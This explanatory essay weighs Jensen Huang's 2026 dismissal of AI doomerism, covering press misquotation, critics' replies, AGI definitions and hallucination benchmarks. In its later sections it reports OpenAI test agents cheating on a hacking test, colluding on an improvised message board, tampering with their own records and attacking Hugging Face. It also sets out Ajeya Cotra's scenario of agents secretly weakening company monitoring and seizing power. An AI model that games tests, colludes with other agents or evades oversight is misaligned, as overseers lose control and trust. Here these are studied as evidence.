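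Several altered quotations are harmless. Klotz quotes Huang as saying that "most of us" grew up enjoying science fiction, but the transcript has "many of us". Insider Gaming repeats the change. Klotz's quotation about the damage being done also includes the word "lately", which doesn't appear in the other outlets' versions. Zuhair's quotation at Wccftech attributes one of Gil's sentences to Huang. It contains the same stumbles as the machine transcript, including "who have who have", so he probably copied automatic captions and missed the change of speaker.

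The paraphrases misrepresented him more. TweakTown wrote that Huang thought concerns about AI "aren't needed" and had done "irreversible harm" to its acceptance. He said "a lot of damage", but he did not say it was permanent or call the concerns unnecessary. Gizmodo reported that he criticized people who warn of an expanding surveillance state, a subject that does not come up in the interview. Both versions make him sound more dismissive than he was.

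### The missing concession

Huang's admission that the doomers say "a lot of very sensible things" contradicts TweakTown's version. Eight articles, including Klotz's and Udinmwen's, left it out, which gave readers the impression that he saw no merit in the other side's case. This omission was probably the most serious fault in the coverage, even though an article could leave the remark out without saying anything false.

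Business Insider included Huang's concession in *Jensen Huang says AI doomerism has 'done a lot of damage'*, reporting that he called it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side entirely. TechSpot and the Windows Central article on doomers report the same. The paraphrase is fair but milder than his original remark, in which he called much of what they say sensible.

PC Gamer quoted the stronger words but put them in the wrong place. In its account, Gil asks whether the doomers want regulatory capture, and Huang says he doesn't know and "instead" admits that they make sensible points. The two remarks were about half an hour apart. PC Gamer left out what Huang went on to tell Gil, that the chief executives' intentions were "clearly deeply conflicted". So the outlet that gave his concession the most prominence also made his accusation look much milder than it was. Business Insider reported both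 the concession and the accusation, according to the extract on Slashdot.

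## How did AI safety advocates and commentators respond?

AI safety advocates paid little attention to Huang's No Priors episode when it came out. The three known direct replies from January 2026 all involve Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a debate podcast on AI risk. The longer criticism came in April and September, in response to later appearances in which Huang repeated some of what he had said on No Priors.

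### The replies in January

Shapira apparently posted his response the day the episode came out, and Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced it the following week in *AI #151*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. Shapira thought Huang's claim that god AI is nowhere near was "debatable". He called Huang's next claim, that no company "practically believes" it is anywhere near god AI, "factually false". He also complained that nobody on the programme had mentioned any of the actual warnings from the well-respected people they were discussing.

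The complaint is accurate. Huang and his hosts discussed who issues the warnings, what their motives might be and what harm the warnings do, but not the reasons people give for them.

Shapira is probably right about the companies too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, including biology and mathematics, could arrive as early as 2026. This is fairly close to the system Huang described. Huang qualified his claim with the word "practically," though, and he may think executives who make such forecasts don't really believe them.

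Mowshowitz was harsher. He wrote that Huang went on the podcast "and lies", which he thought top chief executives often do about checkable facts in the AI debate. He gave no evidence that Huang knew the claim was false, though Huang had argued with Amodei in public often enough to have some idea of what Amodei expects. The item is only a few lines long and ends by recalling that Huang once said AIs should not be able to learn by themselves, a worry he shared with many of the people he now calls doomers.

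Shapira, John Sherman and Michael Zafiris discuss news about AI risk on *Warning Shots*, a weekly podcast from the AI Risk Network. They began their 11 January episode, *NVIDIA's CEO Says AGI Is "Biblical"* (2026), by discussing Huang. They compared his timescale with the view that AGI has already arrived. They also discussed whether Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, marked a tipping point, and how financial incentives shape what AI leaders say.

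The episode's title misreports Huang, whose "biblical" scale was for god AI, not AGI. Its description also claims that the people building AI insist existential risks are far off, while the people using it increasingly think AGI has come. This fits Huang, who builds the chips, but doesn't fit many of the people who build the models. Less than two weeks later, though not in response to Huang, leaders of AI companies said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that it would probably be better if everyone slowed down, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

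Other parts of the discussion addressed his argument more directly. Huang had asked for common sense, and the hosts argued that common-sense extrapolation fails in an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Progress would feel gradual until it suddenly sped up. In their view, anyone who concludes from today's systems that "god AI" is very far away is assuming that the pace won't change much.

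They also partly answered Huang's claim that expecting a god AI makes all policy pointless. They thought regulation and international treaties kept falling short, but noted that local communities had blocked large data centres. They saw data centres as a choke point for the whole industry, because even an AI clever enough to get around any rule would first need hardware to run on.

In an episode of 7 December 2025, before Huang's interview came out, the hosts argued that a collapse in the cost of running AI puts very capable systems within reach of rogue actors and lone researchers. Huang, by contrast, told No Priors that cheap AI is safer because it makes the AIs that monitor it cheap as well. Both effects are possible, and neither he nor the hosts explained why one should outweigh the other.

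Few other direct replies from January have turned up, and none from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists who warn about AI. Hinton had a particular reason to answer, since Huang had cited his forecast about radiologists as a failed prediction. Any of them may have responded in a talk or post that drew little notice.

Huang's opinion was also familiar to people who followed him. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025) introduced an interview with his biographer, Stephen Witt, nine days before the podcast appeared. According to Witt, Huang believes there is zero risk in developing superintelligence, a much stronger claim than any he made on No Priors.

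### Mowshowitz on the Patel interview

In mid-April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Huang for about two hours. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Mowshowitz went through the conversation point by point. He called Huang "an unreliable narrator" with an agenda and a company to promote. He said listeners should apply "bounded distrust", meaning they can expect a speaker like Huang to slant his arguments but still trust him not to cross certain lines.

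Mowshowitz wrote that Huang had kept to those lines in the past and did not "make provably false factual claims". This seems inconsistent with his January accusation that Huang had lied about a verifiable fact. His April article is far more detailed and probably a better guide to his views, although he found "some whoppers" in the new interview too. Mowshowitz also disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, so he stood to gain from the success of the company he was criticising.

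The first hour was about business. Mowshowitz saw no sign in it that Huang considered Nvidia more than an ordinary computer hardware company with uniquely fast growth. His best evidence was Huang's account of how Nvidia missed its chance to invest early in Anthropic. Huang had assumed that Anthropic would raise money from venture capitalists like any other start-up, because he didn't grasp how much computing power it would need. Google and Amazon invested instead, and Anthropic came to rely mainly on their chips.

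Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump administration, found this the most interesting moment of the interview. He pointed out that the Biden officials whom Huang portrays as clueless about technology would have understood Anthropic's needs better than Huang did. The episode also counts somewhat in Huang's favour, because it suggests that his low expectations were probably sincere, at least at the time. If he had privately expected superintelligence and played it down for regulators, he would hardly have passed up Anthropic.

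In the second hour, Patel and Huang argued about whether Nvidia should sell advanced AI chips to China. Patel brought up Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into a company's entire network by itself, and asked whether it would be dangerous for Chinese companies to train something similar. He then described a Chinese AI model that runs best on American chips. Huang said this was good news, and that he would worry if AI models around the world ran best on someone else's hardware.

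Mowshowitz concluded that all Huang cares about is selling chips, but thought critics who called Huang's case completely amoral were "about one notch too harsh". In his view, it is normal for a businessman to want to sell to everyone, and the problem is that Huang keeps misleading people to get permission.

A day later, Shakeel Hashim's article in Transformer, *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, focused on Huang's logic. Huang had said that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better, but also that China already has abundant computing power for training a model like Mythos. Hashim told him to "pick one". He argued that if Chinese chips are just as good, Nvidia isn't losing a great opportunity, and if they are worse, selling Nvidia's would speed up Chinese AI. He put the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold and the resulting lead in AI models at about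 seven months, which he thought was long enough to matter for strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

The case for selling chips to China can be weak even if the doomers are wrong. Sriram Krishnan, an investor who went to work on AI policy at the White House, however, thought one could predict anybody's reaction to the interview from whether they expected the leading laboratories to reach AGI or superintelligence within a few years. Mowshowitz disagreed, because he thought Huang's case for selling to China failed even if AI remained an ordinary technology. Ball similarly argued that Mythos was already enough to make the computing gap matter, whether or not one believed in AGI.

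One exchange did return to Huang's prediction on No Priors that each AI agent would work surrounded by others monitoring it. Huang told Patel that the idea of an agent running around with nobody watching it was "kind of insane". Mowshowitz answered that such agents already exist and that there will be many more. Events in July supported Mowshowitz. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Nvidia later said that its new monitoring software could have stopped them if OpenAI had been using it.

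### Huang's supporters

Donald Trump, Huang's most powerful supporter, telephoned him in September 2026 while he was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in California, and told the audience that AI doom was a hoax. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) reports that Trump also posted that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". Trump gave no reason for thinking the doomers wrong, and his claim went well beyond Huang's January remarks, in which Huang allowed that they make many sensible points.

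The most developed defence of Huang comes from China. *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026), an essay from the news site Guancha that the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished, tries to explain why Huang despises "AI doomsday theory". It appeared a week after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives. His post drew about 90 million views within a day. Other safety researchers then shared their own fears publicly, and some gave estimates of the chance of extinction.

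The essay's main point is that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a figure like 10%, and Huang considers such numbers made up. This is a reasonable criticism of the numbers, but it does not show that the risk is small. It applies equally to Huang, who told CBS News a few days later that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030.

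Guancha also lists failed forecasts, including Hinton's about radiologists and the prediction that AI would write 90% of all code. The coding prediction now looks premature rather than foolish, since AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

The radiology example is better, but the essay also claims that Hinton's forecast discouraged doctors from entering the field and made the shortage worse. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Huang about nearly everything else, also believes that many doctors stayed away. A reader of his article replied that the number of doctors entering radiology training had risen every year from 2020 to 2025. The reader added that AI had barely changed radiologists' daily work, and that demand had grown because other doctors order more scans. This is only an anonymous comment, but if it is right, the forecast did less damage than Huang's supporters think,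 and AI contributed less to radiology's growth than Huang suggested on No Priors.

The essay then contrasts Huang's well-known warning to his staff that the company is thirty days from going out of business, which makes them solve problems, with warnings of a 10% chance of extinction, which make people want to stop. It traces the desire to stop to Western stories such as Prometheus and Frankenstein, in which technology is a transgression, and contrasts them with Chinese legends about the man who discovered fire and the ruler who tamed the floods. This cultural explanation is doubtful, because Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, has joined international warnings about catastrophic AI risk.

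The essay also credits Huang with proposing that several independent bodies examine frontier developers, much as auditors examine a company's accounts. He argued that only laboratories with enormous computing power can create the most serious dangers. In January he had complained about people who asked governments for rules that would suffocate start-ups. Inspecting only the largest laboratories would mostly avoid that problem, and many of the people he calls doomers want something similar.

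Other supporters took up narrower parts of his case. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, circulated Huang's September remarks online. He has also argued that if China depends on Nvidia's chips, American AI models and applications will do well there too. Mowshowitz rejects this but considers it a stronger version of Huang's argument. He thought the business commentator Ed Elson had made the most serious attempt to defend the Patel interview, but it didn't persuade him. In July, Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that unnamed critics of Anthropic and OpenAI shared Huang's suspicion that safety campaigns could entrench the large laboratories.

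Some people who weren't discussing Huang also concluded that talk of doom does damage. After someone allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April, Ball argued that the language of the groups that want to stop AI had always had the potential to cause violence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, replied that people must be able to speak about important matters without deferring to "any madman". Ball criticised what he called a fringe of the AI safety world, whereas Huang had blamed "very well respected people" for scaring off investment.

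Mowshowitz partly agreed with Huang on that last point, saying it would be "a massive mistake" to frighten Americans so badly that they refused to use AI or to train as software engineers. But he thought the public's dislike of AI had very little to do with extinction and came mostly from worries about jobs, fake images, low-quality content and the environment. If he is right, the doomer narrative cannot have caused most of the damage Huang attributes to it.

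That was in April. By mid-September, after Coxon's resignation, a Politico poll found that nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The fear is clearly no longer confined to specialists, but the poll doesn't refute Mowshowitz, because people can tell a pollster this without it affecting how they use or invest in AI.

### Gary Marcus against both sides

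Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI, cited that poll in *Sam Altman says trust me* as a sign that "the doomer narrative is winning", and he was unhappy about it. He had appeared on the BBC the night before, after clips of Altman, Huang and Senator Bernie Sanders, and he found none of the three credible.

Sanders had said that AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Marcus objected that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war reach hundreds of millions and are based on real explosions and known numbers of warheads, whereas the danger from AI is "mere speculation". Even if someone used AI to cause another pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figures killed between 19 and 36 million people, he argued that the toll would be about a tenth of that from a nuclear war. He doubted that AI would ever attack humans on its own, or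 get very far if it did.

The comparison weakens Sanders's claim about nuclear weapons, but it is little help in judging existential risk, because Marcus chose a disaster that humanity had already survived. An event that kills tens of millions of people would also be a catastrophe.

Despite his scepticism, Marcus rejected Huang's assurance that AI companies would not release products until they were safe, calling it a "Pollyanna" view. He pointed to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor and seems to have taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. He compared trusting such companies to letting cigarette makers decide about safety, and he called for federal regulation.

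Marcus's position is therefore awkward for Huang, who tends to link calls for regulation with doomsday scenarios. Marcus thinks the doomers exaggerate but still wants the government to intervene, because he doesn't trust companies to put safety first when they need money. He mainly distrusts OpenAI and doesn't mention how Nvidia earns its money.

### Three kinds of objection

Some of these critics object that Huang misdescribes the people he is arguing with. Shapira made this point in January, noting that nobody had mentioned the warnings themselves. Mowshowitz made it in April, after Huang told Patel that "doomers" who predict the end of work could leave the country short of software engineers. Mowshowitz called this use of the word a slur that lets Huang dismiss anyone worried about any harm from AI. He added that Huang had confused the fear that AI will cause mass unemployment with the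 fear that it will shrink particular occupations. He thought translators already had reason for the second fear, whatever happens to employment as a whole.

The critics' most important objection to the January remarks was that Huang had left out the case for catastrophic risk, but this was the objection they developed least. In their replies, they rarely set out that case themselves or explained why it might hold even if "god AI" is as remote as he thinks.

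Critics raised a larger group of objections about evidence, disputing Huang's claims about AI companies' beliefs, the pace of progress, the monitoring of agents, China's supply of chips and companies' willingness to hold back unsafe products. Strong evidence supported them on agents and on OpenAI's conduct. The dispute over the pace of progress is harder to settle because Huang gave no date for god AI and his critics were often talking about AGI.

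The remaining objection is that Huang is an interested party. The *Warning Shots* hosts raised it in January, and Mowshowitz made it central in April. Hashim noted only in passing that Huang's policies may be good for Nvidia's market share. Hong mentions the objection too, but adds that stronger security against rogue agents would also increase demand for Nvidia's chips, so Huang could profit from some of the fears he dismisses. Huang has also questioned his opponents' motives. He told CBS News in September that the AI leaders who talk about the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then said he didn't know what their motives were.

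## Does the case for catastrophic risk depend on "god AI"?

The case for catastrophic risk does not depend on god AI. An AI could do enormous harm without mastering every science if it was good at a few things, such as breaking into computers and hiding its tracks, and pursued aims its developers never intended. A person with bad intentions could also use a capable model to cause a disaster. Both dangers remain even if god AI is as remote as Huang thinks. In fairness, he brought up god AI while answering a different question. But he has since said that AGI is already here, which makes the remoteness of god AI much less reassuring.

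### God AI, AGI and superintelligence

AGI has no agreed definition, and Huang has used or accepted more than one. In 2023 he defined it as software that does reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence, according to the blog post *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026). In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him a more commercial definition (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Lex Fridman Podcast). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a widely cited definition that compares AI with a well-educated adult. Huang also uses "superintelligence" in his own way, which he explained at the All-In Summit in September, according to a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”* (龙, 2026).

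| Term | Whose definition | What the AI must do | Does Huang think it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| God AI | Huang, January 2026 | Understand human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics "all supremely well" | No, though it may "someday" |
| AGI | Huang, 2023 | Do reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence | In 2023 he expected it within five years |
| AGI | Fridman, March 2026 | Start, grow and run a technology company worth over $1 billion | Yes |
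| AGI | Widely cited | Match or surpass a well-educated adult's versatility and skill | Unclear |
| Superintelligence | Common use | Far exceed people at most mental work | Unclear |
| Superintelligence | Huang, September 2026 | Far exceed people at one narrow job, such as driving | Yes, in some fields |

An AI might write software, plan and persuade better than any person and still not count as "god AI" because it understood proteins no better than a good biologist. Most people would call it superintelligent, and it could be very dangerous.

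Huang also imagines god AI as a single system, but an AI agent can use other programs as tools. Earlier in the No Priors interview he described AI as "a system of models", and Nvidia makes specialist models for proteins and for driving. An agent that could call on a hundred specialist models could do much of what Huang expects of god AI without any one model having all the necessary abilities.

### Huang says AGI has arrived

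Fridman asked Huang how long it would be before an AI could "essentially do your job", meaning start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. He offered five, ten, fifteen or twenty years as possible answers. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

Huang then made the test much easier by pointing out that Fridman had "said a billion" but "didn't say forever". He imagined an AI agent making a little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, after which the business closed. Two billion customers at 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion, but an app that is popular for a few months is hardly a company that somebody has grown and run. Soon afterwards, Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He evidently did not think AI could do his own job, which was where Fridman's definition had started.

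On 6 September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang declared again on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg notes that the post did not mention the billion-dollar test, which she wrongly credits to Huang instead of Fridman. Eleven days earlier, Huang had sounded much less interested in AGI. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that on an earnings call he described it as a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks.

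The objections that Roytburg collected are not very strong either. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten things to test for, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which almost no well-educated adult can do. The economist Basil Halperin said he had to supervise an AI for three hours while it moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but he was using GPT-5.6, an older model than the one Huang praised. Whether Astra counts as AGI depends largely on the definition, and Huang did not give one.

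The All-In Summit followed a week later, and Scribner (2026) covered it on 14 September in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. When a host suggested that AGI had arrived, Huang agreed. He said he needed a self-driving car to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that it was superintelligent in this narrow field because it had a tenth as many accidents as people do. He said the same of AI that makes proteins and AI that screens possible drugs by computer.

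By that standard, chess computers have been superintelligent since the 1990s. People who worry about superintelligence mean an AI that could outdo its human opponents at whatever it needed to do, including planning, persuasion and research. Huang's use of the word makes superintelligence sound familiar and harmless.

None of this contradicts what he said in January, because AGI can exist while god AI remains a fantasy. But if AGI already exists, so does any risk it poses, even if a far more powerful machine is centuries away.

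### What Huang was arguing against

Huang brought up god AI in answer to his host's question about a single dominant model that America ought to keep to itself, not as a summary of what AI safety researchers fear. He had a good case on that question. He said that start-ups, universities and century-old industrial companies all adapt open models to their own specialised work and would "suffocate" without them. A government that restricted open models now to guard a single all-purpose model later would harm these organisations for the sake of something that might never exist.

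Critics such as Liron Shapira, who complained that nobody on the programme discussed the actual warnings, are therefore a little unfair to this answer. Their complaint is more justified for what Huang said a few minutes later, when he condemned "end of the world" narratives in general. God AI was the only example he had given of an AI too powerful to control, so a listener could easily have concluded that doomers believe in god AI and that its absence proves them wrong.

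His argument that a god AI would make all policy pointless is weaker. It applies only to rules meant to restrain the AI after someone has built it. Governments can also regulate the companies that train AI and the data centres they use, and require tests beforehand. Similarly, no law can contain a virus once it has spread around the world, which is a reason to regulate laboratories strictly.

Huang may have meant the argument as a joke at the doomers' expense. On that reading, nobody should take god AI seriously because it would make government pointless, and nobody really thinks government is pointless. This doesn't refute the prediction of god AI, which could be true even if its consequences are absurd or unwelcome.

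A better version of Huang's point is that officials are bad at writing rules for machines nobody has seen, and such rules could easily do more harm than good. At the All-In Summit, he said that regulation should address problems that exist. That principle is sensible for most technologies but works badly for a disaster that could happen only once, because by the time the problem exists it is too late to regulate. Still, Huang himself thinks that only the largest laboratories can create the most serious dangers. That view largely answers his January argument, because governments can use it to decide where to look before a system gets out of control.

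### Whether companies believed they were close

Huang also said that no company "practically believes" it is anywhere near god AI. This is probably true if taken literally. The heads of the frontier developers had made some grand predictions by January 2026, but none is known to have promised a machine that understands everything supremely well.

They had said a good deal about superintelligence, however. In 2024 Dario Amodei forecast an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building superintelligence, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the following month that it was in sight.

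These executives may not plan their businesses as though superintelligence were about to arrive, but anyone who took Huang to mean that the leading companies expected nothing like it soon would have been badly misled.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining what had happened. They described the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

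OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that could not solve theirs began looking for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart. One of them improvised a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

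Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they thought an automated scorer would also check how they had got it and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

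These agents were far from god AI, since they misunderstood their own test, but they made up for it with persistence and numbers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, and one acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unrelated to the work OpenAI had given them. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

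So AI agents can already cooperate on a large scale to do things their developers do not want, and their developers may fail to notice. This is strong evidence that loss of control does not require an all-knowing machine, but much weaker evidence of a threat to humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack gradually stopped after many of their runs ended. They tampered with records of their own actions, but mostly to fool the scorer, and they rarely tried to hide from people.

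The test itself probably encouraged them. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, pointed out that OpenAI had told these agents to hack and that perhaps 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. AI models are well known to cheat when given impossible tasks. Most agents in ordinary businesses do not work under conditions like these.

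Other commenters thought the investigation might have missed worse behaviour. It covered only 7 to 13 July, and the investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model. That model had a minor role in the incident, and its output tended to excuse the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, but it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they found gaps.

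Huang treated the laboratories' recent incidents as engineering faults. He told the All-In audience that the companies should find out why each one happened and fix it, and he was willing to bet that they could prevent all of them from recurring. He may well be right about these faults, which OpenAI could largely have avoided with better isolation. It is harder to know whether companies will keep finding such faults in time as agents become more capable.

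### How it could get worse

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks they may not. In a personal essay, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she describes how a similar incident could end in an AI takeover. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. Large numbers of AI agents sometimes cooperate in pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend.
2. Within about six months, agents will probably be capable of keeping a group of themselves running secretly inside an AI company.
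3. That group could weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer, more capable models over to its side.
4. The company would meanwhile hand more and more of its work to AI, including the development of future models.
5. Governments and armed forces would come to depend on the same systems.
6. The agents could then seize power by force.

The July incident is good evidence for the first step. The second and third require agents that are very good at hacking and avoiding detection, while the fourth and fifth are predictions about what people will do. None of the steps requires an AI with a supreme understanding of physics or genomes, and only the last might need superintelligence in the usual sense, because governments would presumably fight back. A government that already relied on the agents to run its computers and weapons would be easier to defeat, though.

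The argument has other weaknesses. Cotra writes that the incident "feels like" more than half the distance from the cheating that AI models were doing six months earlier to a full takeover. Cotra knows the evidence unusually well, but this is an impression. There is no scale for measuring the distance, and two points do not make a reliable trend. The third step seems the least certain. The July agents had a shared interest in beating the same scorer, and it isn't obvious why a newer model with a different job would join them. Cotra's best evidence that it might is that agents often helped one another when they had nothing to gain.

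One reader of her essay thought that most of the ways AIs might overpower people, such as advanced nanotechnology, robots, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the secret group inside the company, not to the takeover. A third asked why OpenAI didn't test its agents on computers with no internet connection. That would have prevented this attack, but companies want agents to do useful work, much of which requires access to the companies' own systems.

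Huang's remarks at the summit do not address this danger well. He defended recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, as reasonable engineering methods. He said companies could use it internally as long as they tested their products before release. But in Cotra's account the agents take control inside the company, where a test before release might come too late, and the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

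Some people who warn of extinction assume a much more powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would have aims its makers did not choose, and that everyone would die as a result. Huang applied his "biblical" timescale only to god AI. If it also applied to superintelligence, it would be a serious objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, because their warning would lose most of its urgency. But their argument requires a machine that is far better than people at planning and at predicting the world, and such a machine could still be ignorant of many things.

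Deliberate misuse requires even less. The AI doesn't need aims of its own if somebody with bad intentions is directing it, and it may need to be good at only one dangerous thing, such as hacking or biology. Huang's example of a car used as a missile was a case of misuse. He later claimed that AI is already superintelligent at some work with proteins, which makes it harder for him to treat misuse as a distant problem. Still, somebody who designed something harmful on a computer would have a lot left to do to make it and spread it. Even a very deadly attack would probably leave most of humanity alive, so misuse is a better argument for catastrophic risk than for extinction.

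## Do faster progress and less alarm make AI safer?

Huang made four claims about safety on No Priors. He said that fast progress had solved the problem of AI making things up, which has become partly true since he said it. He said that safety begins with a product working as advertised, which is sensible but leaves out most of what the doomers fear. He also said that cheap AIs would monitor one another, but whether that makes AI safer depends on how people organise the monitoring. Finally, he said that talk of doom discourages investment in safer AI, but there is very little evidence for this.

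### Has progress solved grounding?

Huang told No Priors that "we solved grounding", and was proud that the industry had dealt with "hallucination and generating gibberish", one of the sceptics' main complaints. The claim was plainly too strong when he made it. About a month earlier, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) had published a new test, AA-Omniscience, on which all but three models were more likely to make up an answer to a difficult question than to get it right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported four exceptions among 40 models.

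The test consists of factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software, and a model can either answer or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20 has a hallucination rate of 50% (20 out of 40), even though only 20 of its 100 responses were false.

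In November 2026 the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4%. The table adds some earlier results. Its last column is calculated from the two before it. The two versions of the test use different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable.

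| Model | Test version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | about 59% | 92% | about 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 51% | about 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | about 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | about 5 |

The first two rows are the best evidence for Huang. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI cut the rate from 92% to 51% in one generation while the share of correct answers rose. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Google's rate fell 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor, and Argon's rate was much lower still.

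But newer models don't always guess less. On the current version of the test, GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra's 50%, although it answers more questions correctly than almost any other model. Google's Carbon came out a few weeks after Argon and answered many more questions correctly, but its rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

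Argon's caution also meant that it answered fewer questions correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its accuracy was 13 points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and the two ended up with almost the same overall score on the test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A lab has some control over how often its model guesses, and it may have reasons to let the model guess too often. Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know. Even Artificial Analysis' own overall ranking gives accuracy on these questions twice as much weight as not guessing.

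Huang could fairly reply that the test is too harsh. The models take it without searching the web, and he had specifically praised connecting models to search, along with software that has a model do research when it isn't confident. People who use AI with search should see fewer invented facts than these figures suggest. OpenAI's own figures are far lower. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, later the same day, 2%. OpenAI said its corrections were meant to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis measure hallucination differently, so 2% and 51% can both be right about the same model, and people who want to call the problem solved can choose the lower figure.

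Huang himself suggested a stricter standard when discussing robots on the podcast. He said a consumer is delighted if an AI works 90% of the time, but in industry "nobody cares about that" and customers notice only the 10% that fails. Grounding has improved a lot, but by that standard it is still some way from solved.

### Working as advertised

An AI can cause harm by being unreliable, by working well for someone with bad intentions, or by working well toward an aim its developers never gave it. A medical AI might invent a dose, help a poisoner choose one, or learn to tell doctors what they want to hear because they rate it higher when it does. Huang's definition of safety directly covers only the first of these problems.

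In his defence, Huang called performance "the first part" of safety, not the whole of it. He also said that AI was now "able to do what we ask it to do", which is close to what safety researchers want from an AI with the right aims. A model that understands instructions better should misread fewer of them, so this kind of progress also makes AI safer.

AI can also become more capable without becoming safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, and he calls it "pretty misaligned". This is one commentator's judgement, though he says most of the feedback on the model was negative too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a clearer example, because making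 them more capable without changing their aims would make them more dangerous.

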